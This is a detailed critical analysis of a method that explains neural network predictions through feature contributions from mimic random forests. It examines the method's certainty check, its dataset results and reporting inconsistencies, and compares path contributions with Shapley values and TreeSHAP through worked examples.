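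Setosa is an odd nearest match, because no setosa in the dataset has a petal longer than 1.9 cm and this flower's petal is 5.1 cm long. The match arises because flower 3's contributions are towards versicolor, while the setosa medians are towards setosa. Palczewska and Marchese Robinson state in the documentation of their software, *featureContributions* (2019), that for a model with more than two classes it calculates contributions towards whichever class the forest predicts for the instance. Petal width contributes +0.40 towards versicolor for flower 3 and +0.44 towards setosa in the medians, and the check treats these as similar although they support different classes. With only two classes, the software calculates all contributions towards the same class, so the problem does not arise. Five of the eight datasets in the 2021 experiments have three classes.

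A rough reconstruction suggests that if the check compared contributions towards the same class, it would still reject flower 3's explanation, but the nearest class would be virginica, the flower's true class. For setosa, petal width contributes exactly twice as much as petal length, which suggests that two trees separated the setosas from the other flowers by petal width and one by petal length. If so, flower 3's contributions towards setosa would be about −0.11 for petal length and −0.23 for petal width. Each feature's contributions to the three classes add up to zero, so the contributions towards virginica would be +0.03 for sepal length, −0.11 for sepal width, +0.24 for petal length and −0.18 for petal width. The distances would then be about 0.75 to setosa, 0.57 to versicolor and 0.48 to virginica.

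The check also does not account for how far away the nearest class is. The largest distance between representatives is 0.27, while flower 3 is at least 0.37 from all of them, so its contributions are not typical of any class. If versicolor had been the nearest class at the same distance of 0.37, the explanation would have passed. The paper leaves a distance threshold to future work. The check also omits the vote share, which the 2014 study recommended considering together with the contributions. For flower 3, a vote of two to one would already have been a reason for caution.

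### What a botanist could conclude about flower 3

A botanist could conclude that the forest classified the flower as versicolor mainly because of its narrow petal, and that the petal's length counted against this. The botanist could also conclude that these contributions are unusual for a versicolor, since petal length normally supports that class the most in this forest.

The forest also classified the flower as versicolor, but the network may have reached that class by a different combination of measurements, so the botanist could not conclude that the network chose it because of the narrow petal. The network is wrong about this flower, but the botanist would know that only from the true class, not from the rejection. The flower's proximity to setosa in the check is also no reason to think that it might be a setosa.

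The botanist could test more directly whether petal width mattered to the network by entering the same flower with a petal width of 2 cm and checking whether the network now classifies it as virginica. The botanist could then restore the width and change the length. These tests use the network itself and take only a few runs for a single flower.

### What it means that flowers 1 and 2 pass

Flowers 1 and 2 pass the check with a distance of zero, because their contributions equal the medians of their classes. This is unsurprising with three small trees, since many flowers take the same paths and therefore have the same contributions. Flower 2 has one of the widest petals in the dataset, at 2.5 cm, but a virginica with a narrower petal would have the same contributions if it ended in the same leaves. The contributions therefore apply to a whole region of possible measurements and don't distinguish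 flower 2 from the other flowers in that region.

Passing the check also does not show that the network used the features with large contributions. The forest learns only the network's classes, so if two networks gave every flower the same class, their mimic forests and check results would be the same, apart from random differences in training, even if one network relied on petal length and the other on petal width. The check compares patterns of contributions within the forest and never measures a feature's importance in the network, so a high pass rate does not support the conclusion of Palczewska and colleagues that the contributions represent the true importance of the features for the network.

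According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Iris* page, a linear boundary can separate one of the three types from the other two. That type is setosa, and either petal measurement is enough to identify it. Every setosa petal is shorter than 2 cm and narrower than 0.7 cm, while all the others are at least 3 cm long and 1 cm wide. A network could therefore recognise setosas by petal length, petal width or both. The forest's contributions of 0.22 and 0.44 probably reflect only which feature each of the three trees happened to use.

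### The table of virginica patterns

Both versions of the 2021 work list the patterns of contributions among 42 correctly classified virginicas to illustrate the use of clusters. The last column here gives the sum of each row.

| Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width | Flowers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.65 | 25 | 1.91 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 9 | 1.91 |
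| −0.32 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 2 | 1.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.91 |
| 0.18 | 0.92 | 5.48 or 548 | −0.74 | 1 | see below |
| 0 | −0.75 | 1.91 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.18 | 0.25 | 1.55 | −0.07 | 1 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.91 | −0.25 | 1 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.66 | 2.43 | 1 | 2.07 |

Of the 42 flowers in the table, 34 have one of only two sets of contributions. Five of the nine rows add up to 1.91, which is impossible under the paper's definition because an instance's contributions add up to the difference between two shares, and that cannot exceed 1.

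The numbers are most likely sums over three trees, not divided by the number of trees. A third of 1.91 is 0.637, which implies a plausible baseline of 0.363 for flowers that all three trees classify as virginica. If this inference is right, the table departs from the usual output of the software, which divides by the number of trees according to Welling's documentation for another package that calculates contributions. The box plots beside the table have the same problem, with an axis that reaches 2.5 for virginica.

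The entry in the fifth row appears to be a misprint. Palczewska and colleagues print it as 5.48 in the conference version and 548 in the manuscript. If the correct value is 0.548, the row adds up to 0.91, the same as the next row. Dividing 0.91 by three and adding the baseline of 0.363 gives about 0.667, which fits a flower that two of the three trees classified as virginica. The totals of 1.88 and 2.07 still do not fit, so the table may contain other errors.

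If sums replaced averages for both the flower and the representatives, every distance in the check would triple and the nearest class would stay the same. But a reader of the table would think that the features had three times the effect they have in the forest.

### Extracted rules and contributions

The manuscript also compares each class's median contributions with the six pruned rules of the three-tree iris forest. Petal length has the largest contribution for setosa and appears in its only remaining rule. Petal width has the largest contribution for virginica and appears in all of its remaining rules, while sepal width contributes little and appears in only one. The manuscript suggests that contributions could show which conditions in a rule matter most, but notes that the comparison is easy to see only when few rules remain.

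This agreement is to be expected, since the rules and the contributions describe the same trees. It doesn't provide independent evidence about the network.

The two descriptions complement each other, as flower 3 shows. All three trees in this forest classify it as versicolor. One of the rules assigns flowers to versicolor if their petals are longer than 2.45 cm and no wider than 1.55 cm. Flower 3's petals are 1.5 cm wide, only half a millimetre below the limit, which its contributions would not reveal. Another rule, which the pruning removed, assigns flowers to versicolor if their petals are longer than 4.95 cm and no wider than 1.55 cm. Passing this length test almost certainly lowers the share of versicolor, because only two versicolors in the dataset have petals that long, compared with 44 virginicas. The contributions would show this as a negative number, whereas a reader of the rule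 could think that a long petal is a reason for versicolor.

The forest behind the rules is probably not the one in the three-flower example, where the vote on flower 3 was apparently two to one. The features with the largest median contributions also differ:

| Class | Three-flower example | Comparison with rules |
|---|---|---|
| setosa | petal width | petal length |
| versicolor | petal length | petal width |
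| virginica | petal length | petal width |

For setosa, the printed rules explain the difference. Two of these three trees separate the setosas by petal length and one by petal width, the opposite of what the numbers suggest for the other forest. The paper does not specify whether the two forests mimic the same network, so some of the differences for the other classes could come from the networks. Still, the two forests disagree about which petal measurement matters more for every type of iris.

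## Eight datasets: how often the explanations passed the authors' check

To find out how often explanations pass the certainty check, Palczewska and colleagues ran the whole procedure 50 times on each of eight datasets. They report that users can trust the contributions for about 80% of new instances if the network is well trained. However, they counted only how often a class derived from the forest's contributions matched the network's class.

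### The networks and the data

The networks were small, even for 2021. Each had one hidden layer and trained for at most 50 iterations. The iris network had three or four hidden units, by the authors' rule for choosing that number, and roughly 30 weights. Palczewska and colleagues write that the method works for any opaque model, whatever its architecture. The procedure would run on a deep network, since it needs only the network's predicted classes, but the experiment didn't include any deep networks, so it doesn't show how well a forest would copy one.

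In each of the 50 runs, the authors randomly split the dataset into 60% training, 20% test and 20% new instances, as with the irises, and trained a new network and a new forest. The results are averages over all the runs.

The authors did not try to make the networks accurate. In the German credit records and the teaching evaluations, they entered categories such as the course instructor as plain numbers. A network then treats instructor 20 as twice instructor 10, although the numbering has no meaning. In the longer manuscript, Palczewska and colleagues acknowledge that this is poor practice and explain that they wanted both "good" and "bad" networks.

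Each forest had as many trees as its dataset has features, from four for the irises to 255 for COX2, the set of enzyme inhibitors. The authors chose these numbers to avoid overfitting on datasets with few features. That is hard to reconcile with the manuscript's claim that forests do not overfit, and the earlier breast tissue study used 500 trees for 17 features. With four or five trees, a single tree that votes differently shifts the vote share by 20 to 25 percentage points, so the contributions depend more on chance.

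Three of the datasets differ from their descriptions or have known faults. The paper names the "Diagnostic" breast cancer data, the set of 569 samples from the earlier study, but its table lists 683 samples with nine features. Those figures fit the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992), which has nine features, such as clump thickness, and 699 samples, some with missing values. The authors probably left out the incomplete samples. For COX2, R Documentation's *COX-2 Activity Data* lists 467 compounds, but the experiment used 190. Excluding the 53 compounds of indeterminate activity would explain only part of the difference.

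The widely used German credit data have a more serious problem. The information on what each code means contains severe errors, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data. The 2021 work cites the repository as it was in 2016, before the correction. The errors don't affect how well a forest copies a network, because both receive the same numbers. But a banker who looked up a feature with a large contribution could find the wrong meaning.

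### Accuracy, fidelity and pass rates

The other datasets are chemical analyses of wines, measurements of wheat kernels (seeds) and artificial waveforms. The table orders all eight by the network's accuracy on new instances. The accuracy and fidelity figures come from the manuscript, and the pass rates are calculated from the average number of instances that passed.

| Dataset | New instances | Features | Classes | Network accuracy | Fidelity | Passed (medians) | Passed (clusters) |
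|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine | 37 | 13 | 3 | 98.2% | 94.1% | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| breast cancer | 137 | 9 | 2 | 97.0% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 97.1% |
| iris | 30 | 4 | 3 | 94.6% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| seeds | 42 | 7 | 3 | 93.2% | 92.2% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| waveform | 1,002 | 21 | 3 | 85.9% | 84.1% | 67.3% | 74.4% |
| German credit | 200 | 20 | 2 | 73.6% | 81.4% | 80.5% | 90.0% |
| COX2 | 38 | 255 | 2 | 67.6% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 76.3% |
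| teaching | 31 | 5 | 3 | 53.3% | 93.4% | 71.0% | 87.1% |

Palczewska and colleagues call the values in the fidelity column the forest's accuracy. These values must measure fidelity, because the manuscript uses the network's answers as the ground truth for the forest. The result on the teaching data confirms this, since a forest trained on the answers of such an inaccurate network could hardly predict the true class for 93% of new evaluations.

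The network's and the forest's values for the area under the curve (AUC) are not comparable. The AUC measures how well a model ranks instances of one class above those of another, with 0.5 for guessing. The network's AUC measures its agreement with the true classes, while the forest's measures its agreement with the network. The manuscript nevertheless compares them, noting that the forest's AUC is sometimes higher and suggesting that this is because the forest had more training instances.

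The forests also copied some networks less well than the manuscript suggests. It reports a fidelity of around 95% for all datasets except COX2, but this is true only on the training data. On new instances, fidelity was 84.1% for the waveforms and 81.4% for German credit. For COX2, it fell from 94.7% on the training data to 76.6%. That forest was trained on 152 molecules with 255 features each, so many different sets of tests would have fitted the training labels.

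Even the 81.4% fidelity for German credit may overstate how well the forest mimics the network. Of the 1,000 applicants, 700 are good risks, so a model that always answered "good" would be right 70% of the time, nearly as often as the network. If the network also answered "good" for 70% of new applicants, a forest that ignored every feature and always answered "good" would have a fidelity of 70%. The paper does not report how often the network gave each answer, so we can't tell how much better the actual forest did than one that always answered "good".

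Three of the networks also fell short of the standard the manuscript cites for a good model, an AUC above 0.7. On new instances, the AUC was 0.66 for German credit, 0.67 for COX2 and 0.64 for the teaching data, yet the manuscript describes the networks as suitable for all eight datasets.

### The figure of 80%

The 80% in the abstract seems to be an average over all eight datasets, including those with weak networks, although the abstract describes it as an average for well-trained networks. The eight pass rates with medians average 80.6%. Pooling all 1,517 new instances gives 80.1% with clusters, though two thirds of those instances are waveforms. For the four datasets that Palczewska and colleagues single out for their accurate networks (iris, breast cancer, wine and seeds), the mean is 88% with medians and 94% with clusters.

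The paper's conclusion also describes the 80% inaccurately, as the share of instances for which the authors could tell whether the explanation was certain. The check gives a result for every instance, and the 80% is the share that passed.

They attribute the differences between datasets to how well the network was trained, arguing that the network's errors carry over to the forest. The waveform dataset is a counterexample. Noise in the data limits even the best possible classifier to 86% accuracy, according to mldata's *datasets-UCI waveform-5000* (2010), a page in an online collection of datasets. The network reached 85.9%, so it could hardly have been better trained, yet its explanations had the lowest pass rates of any dataset.

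The waveforms are probably difficult for the forest rather than for the network. Each class combines two of three base waves, with random noise in all 21 features, so a classifier has to combine many noisy measurements. A network adds them up, whereas a tree tests one at a time. According to the same notes from mldata, a single decision tree reached an accuracy of only 72%, although it had only 300 training instances.

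A weak network isn't necessarily hard to copy, as the teaching data show. It can still affect the check, because the class representatives come only from correctly classified instances. The teaching network was right on about 67 of the 120 evaluations in the forest's training data, so the representatives of the three classes could be drawn from at most about 67 evaluations.

### Passing the check and agreeing with the network

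The forest's fidelity, the share of cases in which it predicts the network's class, averages 89.5% over the eight datasets. The check would pass at the same rate if it used the forest's class. The contributions predict the network's class less often than the forest does, by about nine percentage points with medians and less than two with clusters.

With medians, the pass rate is 1 to 3 points below the fidelity in the three datasets with two classes, and 7 to 22 points below it in the five with three classes. With two classes, the contributions all refer to the same class, so an instance with many votes for a class tends to be near that class's representative, and the check usually repeats the forest's classification.

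With three classes, the contributions refer to whichever class the forest predicts, which led to the odd match between flower 3 and setosa. Such matches, if common, would explain the lower pass rates. The plots of the medians fit this explanation. The axis runs from −0.2 to +0.2 for breast cancer but starts at zero for seeds, as it would if each class's contributions supported that class. But a third class also adds another way for the check to be wrong, so the pattern does not prove that the software is responsible. Recalculating the contributions towards one fixed class at a time would show whether it is.

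Palczewska and colleagues conclude that clusters seem to work better than medians. More explanations passed with clusters in every dataset, but this is an improvement only if the additional explanations should have passed, and some in the German credit data should not have.

On average, 180 of the 200 new applicants passed the check with clusters, while the forest and the network agreed on about 163. At least 17 applicants, or between 8% and 9%, must therefore have passed although the forest and the network gave them different classes:

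share that passed despite disagreement ≥ pass rate − fidelity = 90.0% − 81.4% = 8.6%

This share is a minimum, and the true share could be as high as 18.6% if every applicant on whom the two models disagreed passed the check. When an applicant passes despite the disagreement, a loan officer following the authors' rule would trust the contributions as an explanation of the network's "bad risk" even though the forest answered "good risk", or the reverse.

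An invented applicant shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature makes all the contributions and the baseline for "bad risk" is 0.30. For a typical good risk, 10% of the trees vote "bad", so the contribution is −0.20. For a typical bad risk, 80% do, so it is +0.50. For the new applicant, 48% of the trees vote "bad", so the forest predicts "good". But the contribution is +0.18, which is closer to +0.50 than to −0.20, so the check assigns the applicant to "bad". If the network also predicted "bad", the explanation passes.

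Also rejecting the explanation whenever the forest and the network disagree would prevent this. Both predicted classes are already available when the check runs. The authors apply such a condition when they choose the training instances for the representatives, but not to the new instances they want to explain.

### How often the network was right

The check could still be useful as a warning if the network were wrong more often when an explanation failed. Palczewska and colleagues claim that it can filter out correct predictions with certain contributions, and they print counts of correct and incorrect network predictions for both outcomes. These are the counts for the check with medians, again as averages over 50 runs:

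| Dataset | Network right when the explanation passed | Network right when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| wine | 29 of 31 (94%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| breast cancer | 127 of 130 (98%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| iris | 26 of 27 (96%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| seeds | 33 of 35 (94%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| waveform | 585 of 674 (87%) | 107 of 328 (33%) |
| German credit | 127 of 161 (79%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
| COX2 | 21 of 28 (75%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
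| teaching | 19 of 22 (86%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

By these counts, the check often flags doubtful predictions. In seven of the eight datasets, the network was right less often when the explanation failed, and for breast cancer the difference is very large. For German credit, the network was right slightly more often when the explanation failed. The difference is larger with clusters, where the network was right for 19 of the 20 applicants whose explanations failed and 145 of the 180 whose explanations passed. In that case, a bank that reviewed only the applicants with failed explanations would have seen just one of the network's 36 errors.

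The network's own output scores or the share of trees that agree could also warn a user about doubtful predictions, and both are simpler than the check. The experiment did not compare the check with either, so it is unclear whether the feature contributions add anything.

### Correct predictions that do not add up

The counts of correct predictions contain an unexplained inconsistency. The number of instances the network classifies correctly should be the same whether the explanations are later checked with medians or clusters. In the waveform data, the network has 585 + 107 = 692 correct predictions with medians and 663 + 98 = 761 with clusters. Neither total matches the 85.9% accuracy on 1,002 instances, which implies about 861 correct predictions.

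The total is higher with clusters in all eight datasets, so rounding is an unlikely explanation. The German credit totals are 159 and 164, but the accuracy implies about 147. In the teaching data, the network was supposedly right on 22 of the evaluations that passed with clusters, but an accuracy of 53.3% allows only about 17 correct predictions among all 31. Even the conference paper's figure of 0.64 allows only about 20.

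The counts may refer to the class given by the contributions instead of the network's class. The totals could then differ, because medians and clusters can assign an instance to different classes. When an explanation passes, the two classes are the same, so the middle column of the table would not change. But the results for failed explanations would reverse in datasets with two classes, where one of the two conflicting classes must be right. The network would be right on only 7 of the 39 German credit applicants whose explanations failed, and on 5 of the 7 such breast cancer samples. The check would work well as a warning for German credit and less well for breast cancer, the opposite of the printed result.

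This reading also leaves a discrepancy for the waveforms with medians, because it implies that the network made at most 585 + 221 = 806 correct predictions, still well below 861.

The counts for failed explanations are therefore unreliable, but the network's accuracy when the explanation passed can still be compared with its accuracy on all new instances. Accuracy was higher when the explanation passed by about 5 percentage points for German credit and 7 for COX2, but by only 1 or 2 for breast cancer, iris, seeds and the waveforms. For wine, it was lower, which casts doubt on the counts for passed explanations too. If these differences are roughly right, passing the check is only a slight reason to believe the network's prediction is correct.

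### Correct predictions and true importance

Even if the check reliably warned of wrong predictions, it would not show which features the network used, because the pass rate would be the same if the contributions belonged to the wrong features. Palczewska and colleagues nevertheless conclude directly from pass rates above 80% that the contributions represent the true importance of the features for the network.

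Suppose a programming error swapped the contributions of petal length and petal width for every flower. The class representatives would contain the same error. For flower 3, the squared differences from setosa would still add up to 0.1345, and the distance would still be 0.3667. Flower 1 would still match setosa exactly. Every flower would get the same result, although a botanist would read that petal length mattered when it was petal width. Reversing the sign of every contribution would also leave all the distances, and therefore the results, unchanged.

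A test that uses the contributions themselves to make the prediction can detect a reversed sign. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures explanation methods this way, by converting their explanations into predictors and comparing these with the original model. It describes a programming mistake that reversed every explanation from LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. The resulting predictor did worse than one that always predicted the mean. The software now checks for this mistake by applying LIME to a model whose output is known to rise with one feature and confirming that the feature's coefficient is positive.

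The forest's contributions would pass a test of the first kind, because adding them to the baseline gives the forest's vote share, but passing would only confirm that they describe the forest correctly. The second kind of test, on a model whose use of a feature is known in advance, is closer to what the claim about true importance requires, but the 2021 experiment included no test of this kind.

The authors could also have tested every new instance in the eight datasets as the botanist tested flower 3, by changing one feature at a time and running the result through the network. If the contributions reflect each feature's importance in the network's prediction, changing a feature with a large contribution should alter the network's class more often than changing one with a small contribution. Contributions do not measure the effect of such changes exactly, but the test would at least depend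 on how the network itself uses the features.

A high-fidelity copy can also miss some of the network's predictive skill. *Faithful to What?* (2025) compares a network that predicts medical insurance costs with a linear model that copies it. The copy matched the network closely, with a score of 0.92, but was worse at predicting the actual costs. It lacked whatever the network had learnt beyond the linear pattern, so any explanation based on the copy would leave that out too.

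### Unfinished work and later uses

Palczewska and colleagues leave the missing distance threshold and other measures of distance to future research. They also propose checking whether the contributions agree with other explanation methods for the same predictions. Without this comparison, the experiment cannot show whether copying the network with a forest has any advantage over LIME or SHAP.

The manuscript by Palczewska and colleagues adds an investigation of how errors pass from the network to the forest, and ways to reduce false negatives (presumably sound explanations that the check rejects). The researchers also plan a test on data with hundreds of features, as real problems in chemistry and biology have. COX2, with 255 features, already comes close to such a test, and the forest copied the network worst on that dataset. One remedy the authors do not mention would be to have the network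 label additional inputs, as TREPAN does.

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the experiment, and the authors do not seem to have published the comparison they planned. Researchers have continued to explain networks through forests, as in Romero-Gainza and Stewart's work on soybean leaves, but without the certainty check.

*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) describes a forest of 100 trees that mimics the automated essay scoring of DeBERTa, a transformer language model far larger than any network in the 2021 experiment. The forest learns from DeBERTa's numerical scores instead of from classes alone, and SHAP values replace the feature contributions. The study compares the forest's fidelity with that of the alternatives before interpreting any SHAP values, and it states that these values directly explain only the forest. DeBERTa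 processes the text of an essay, but the forest receives only a list of measured features, so anything in the text that the features do not capture can affect the score without appearing in the explanation. The 2021 experiment did not have this problem.

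## Cough and fever: how the order of splits changes the contributions

A mimic forest's feature contributions could be misleading even if the forest agreed with the network on every possible instance, because the contributions depend on the order of the splits in the trees as well as on what the trees predict. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) demonstrate this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two small trees that predict a patient's risk score from cough and fever.

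| Cough | Fever | Score in Model A | Score in Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 10 |
| yes | yes | 80 | 90 |

Each row holds a quarter of the training patients, so the average score is 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B. Model B gives the same scores as Model A, plus 10 points for every patient with a cough.

In Model A, both symptoms separate high scores from low ones equally well, and the tree happens to test fever first. In Model B, cough separates them better. Patients with a cough score 50 on average and those without score 0, whereas patients with a fever average 45 and those without average 5. The tree therefore tests cough first.

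The calculation for a patient with both symptoms is the same as for the irises, except that it uses the average score in each node instead of a class's share.

| Model | Baseline | After the first test | After the second test | Cough | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 (fever) | 80 (cough) | +40 | +20 |
| B | 25 | 50 (cough) | 90 (fever) | +25 | +40 |

Cough contributes 40 points in Model A but only 25 in Model B, although it raises the score more in Model B. Fever also receives a larger contribution than cough in Model B, when it should receive a smaller one.

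### Why the order matters

In Model A, the first symptom tested raises the average only from 20 to 40, because half of the patients who have it lack the other symptom. The second raises it from 40 to 80. Moving cough from second place to first therefore lowers its contribution by 20 points, and its larger effect in Model B raises it by only 5, so cough's contribution in Model B is 40 − 20 + 5 = 25.

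The order of the splits matters when features interact, as cough and fever do here, or when they are correlated. If the two symptoms were uncorrelated and each added 40 points regardless of the other, each would contribute 20 points in either order.

The differences grow with more features. Suppose a molecule is toxic exactly when it contains four particular substructures, each of which appears independently in half of the molecules. As a tree tests for the four in turn and finds each one, the share of toxic molecules rises from 1/16 to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1. The first substructure contributes only 1/16 and the last 1/2, although all four are equally necessary. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, find this pattern troubling because trees tend to test the most important features first and so give them the least credit.

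If either of two substructures is enough to make a molecule toxic, the error is reversed. A molecule that contains both reaches a leaf where every molecule is toxic as soon as the tree tests for the first substructure. The first therefore receives all the credit and the second none, although a chemist who removed only the first would still have a toxic molecule.

### Shapley values and consistency

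Shapley values avoid this dependence on one order by averaging each feature's contribution over all possible orders, of which there are two when there are two symptoms. For each order, we start from the average prediction, reveal the patient's features one at a time, and credit each feature with the change it causes.

| Order | Cough in A | Fever in A | Cough in B | Fever in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
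| cough first | 20 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| fever first | 40 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| average | 30 | 30 | 35 | 30 |

The 45 comes from Model B's average, which is 45 among patients with a fever and rises to 90 among those who also have a cough. The two symptoms have equal Shapley values in Model A, but cough has the larger one in Model B. In both models, the Shapley values add up to the same total as the contributions along the path (path contributions).

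For M features, let v(S) be the average prediction when we know only the features in a set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley values have a property that Lundberg and colleagues call consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's effect stays the same or grows, whichever other features we already know, the feature's value does not fall. Cough meets this condition because its effect grows from 20 to 25 when we know nothing else and from 40 to 45 when we know about the fever. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Its path contribution falls from 40 to 25 because the formula uses cough's effect with the fever known before the change,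 but its effect with nothing else known afterward.

Lundberg and colleagues cite a proof that Shapley values are the only contributions that are consistent, add up to the prediction, and are zero for a feature with no effect. The proof takes as given v(S), the average prediction when only the features in S are known, but there are several ways to calculate that average.

The 2018 paper also tested whether people find equal credit natural. The researchers showed Model A's tree to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them that a cough and a fever had raised someone's risk from 20 to 80. The participants were then asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal division. Fewer people gave more points to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the path contributions do.

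This is limited support for Shapley values. The participants saw one symmetrical tree, for which any rule that treats cough and fever alike would give 30 to each, and they did not see Model B, where the inconsistency appears. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues extended the comparison to 12 scenarios and found that Shapley values matched the consensus answer in all of them, while path contributions did not. Those scenarios also used simple models, and agreement with intuition does not show that the values help anyone predict what a model will do.

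Another test from 2018 measured changes in the output of a model that predicted the sentiment of tweets about airlines from their words. For each of 2,928 tweets, the researchers found the word with the most negative value, replaced its entry with that of a random training tweet, and ran the model again. The predictions rose most when Shapley values had picked the word. But the model was boosted, meaning that each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, so the advantage may be smaller in a random forest.

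### How far a forest reduces the problem

A random forest partly reduces the effect of split order because its trees test the features in different orders. If each tree picked its first symptom at random, about half would test cough first. In Model B, cough would contribute 25 in those trees and 45 in the rest, an average of 35, which is its Shapley value. Lundberg and colleagues prove this in general for features with two values. If infinitely many trees choose their tests completely at random and grow fully, each path tests the features in a random order, so averaging over the trees averages over all orders.

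Ordinary forests choose less randomly. They draw several features for each split and take the best. Suppose Model B's data also contain two irrelevant features, and the algorithm draws two of the four for each split. Cough is in three of the six possible pairs and wins each time. Fever wins in the two pairs where it faces an irrelevant feature. Of the trees that begin with a symptom, three fifths therefore begin with cough:

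cough: 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 45 = 33

fever: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 32

Cough is now correctly ahead of fever, but by 1 point instead of 5. The forest has removed most of the error in this example, but its contributions still differ from the Shapley values.

The contributions also depend on the number of trees. In Model A, if each tree chooses its first symptom at random, cough contributes 20 or 40 in each tree. Over 500 trees, the average will usually be within a point of 30. With three trees, it can only be 20, 26.7, 33.3 or 40, and all three trees have a one in four chance of using the same order. The smallest mimic forests of Palczewska and colleagues, with about four trees, may therefore give very different contributions for two features that matter equally.

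### When forest importances are Shapley values

*From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result about the mean decrease of impurity (MDI). MDI is a standard measure of a feature's importance in the whole forest, and it adds up how much the splits on the feature reduce the mixing of classes. The paper's local version follows one instance along its path and credits each feature with the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the class. Under the conditions below, these local importances are exactly the Shapley values of the reduction in entropy.

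| Condition in the proof | Ordinary forest |
|---|---|
| one randomly drawn feature at each split | the best of several drawn features |
| categorical features, with a branch for every value | often continuous features, with two branches at a threshold |
| infinitely many training instances | a finite dataset, such as 120 irises |
| infinitely many fully grown trees | a few trees to a few thousand, sometimes stopped early |

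Local importances and path contributions explain different quantities. If a class's share rises from a quarter to a half at a test, the path contribution towards the class is +0.25. But entropy rises from 0.81 to 1 bit, because an even split is more uncertain than one to three, so the local importance is −0.19. Sutera and colleagues note that the result about random trees extends to path contributions, in line with the proof by Lundberg and colleagues.

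An ordinary forest does not meet these conditions, and more data alone would not fix this. Sutera and colleagues give an example with two features, two outcomes and unlimited data. The first feature carries more information about outcome 1 than about outcome 2, both by itself (0.091 against 0.002 bits) and when the other feature is known (0.269 against 0.243). But when each tree always takes the better split, the feature's importance in the forest is 0.091 for outcome 1 and 0.243 for outcome 2. As with cough, the ranking is reversed because the tree for outcome 1 tests the feature first and the tree for outcome 2 tests it second.

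In practice, path contributions and Shapley values often give similar results in large forests. On images of handwritten digits, Sutera and colleagues found an average correlation close to 1 between the two in forests of 1,000 trees, even when the trees chose their features less randomly. *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems* also reports extremely high correlations and very similar rankings in random forests. Experts with a large forest may therefore lose little by using path contributions, which are much faster to calculate, for most instances. The evidence does not cover forests of three or four trees.

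### Two trees with the same predictions

The usual way to calculate Shapley values for trees is TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018. Applying the Shapley formula directly takes time proportional to 2 to the power of the number of features, which is over a million for 20 features. TreeSHAP replaces this factor with the square of the tree's depth, which is 100 for a tree with ten levels. When a tree tests a feature whose value is unknown, the original version follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the node's training instances.

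This makes TreeSHAP consistent for a given set of averages, but the averages still depend on the tree's structure. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two trees that always produce the same output but have different TreeSHAP values. The trees use two features, X₁ and X₂, each either low or high.

| X₁ | X₂ | Share of instances | Output |
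|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 33% | 2.03 |
| high | low | 1% | 2.03 |
| low | high | 27% | 1 |
| high | high | 39% | 2 |

Tree 1 tests X₂ first and tests X₁ only if X₂ is high. Tree 2 tests X₁ first, then X₂ in both branches. Splitting first on X₁ reduces the spread of the outputs almost as much as splitting first on X₂, so small differences in the training data could lead an algorithm to grow either tree.

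For an instance with low X₁ and high X₂, the output is 1 and the baseline is 1.74. The difference of −0.74 divides as follows, calculated from the shares and outputs above.

| Method | X₁ in Tree 1 | X₂ in Tree 1 | X₁ in Tree 2 | X₂ in Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| path contributions | −0.591 | −0.149 | −0.174 | −0.567 |
| TreeSHAP | −0.490 | −0.250 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| marginal Shapley values | −0.395 | −0.345 | −0.395 | −0.345 |

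TreeSHAP only halves the disagreement between the trees. X₁ has the larger effect in Tree 1 and X₂ has the larger effect in Tree 2. The same reversal affects every instance of this kind, and these instances make up 27% of the data.

The cause is the correlation between the features. Suppose we know only that X₂ is high. Tree 1 goes to the node for high X₂ and averages over the instances there, 41% of which have low X₁. That gives 1.59. Tree 2 tests X₁ at the root, where 60% of all instances have low X₁, and the average is 1.40. If the features were independent, the two percentages would agree, apart from chance differences in the sample. Iris petal length and width are strongly correlated, so mimic forests for the irises could easily have this problem.

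Marginal Shapley values, in the last row, solve it with a different average. They keep the known features at the instance's values, take the unknown ones from other instances in the data, run the model on each combination, and average the outputs:

v(S) = average of f(the instance's values for S, another instance's values for the rest)

Here f is the model's output. The calculation uses nothing else about the model, so trees with the same outputs get the same values. It also works directly on the network, without a forest.

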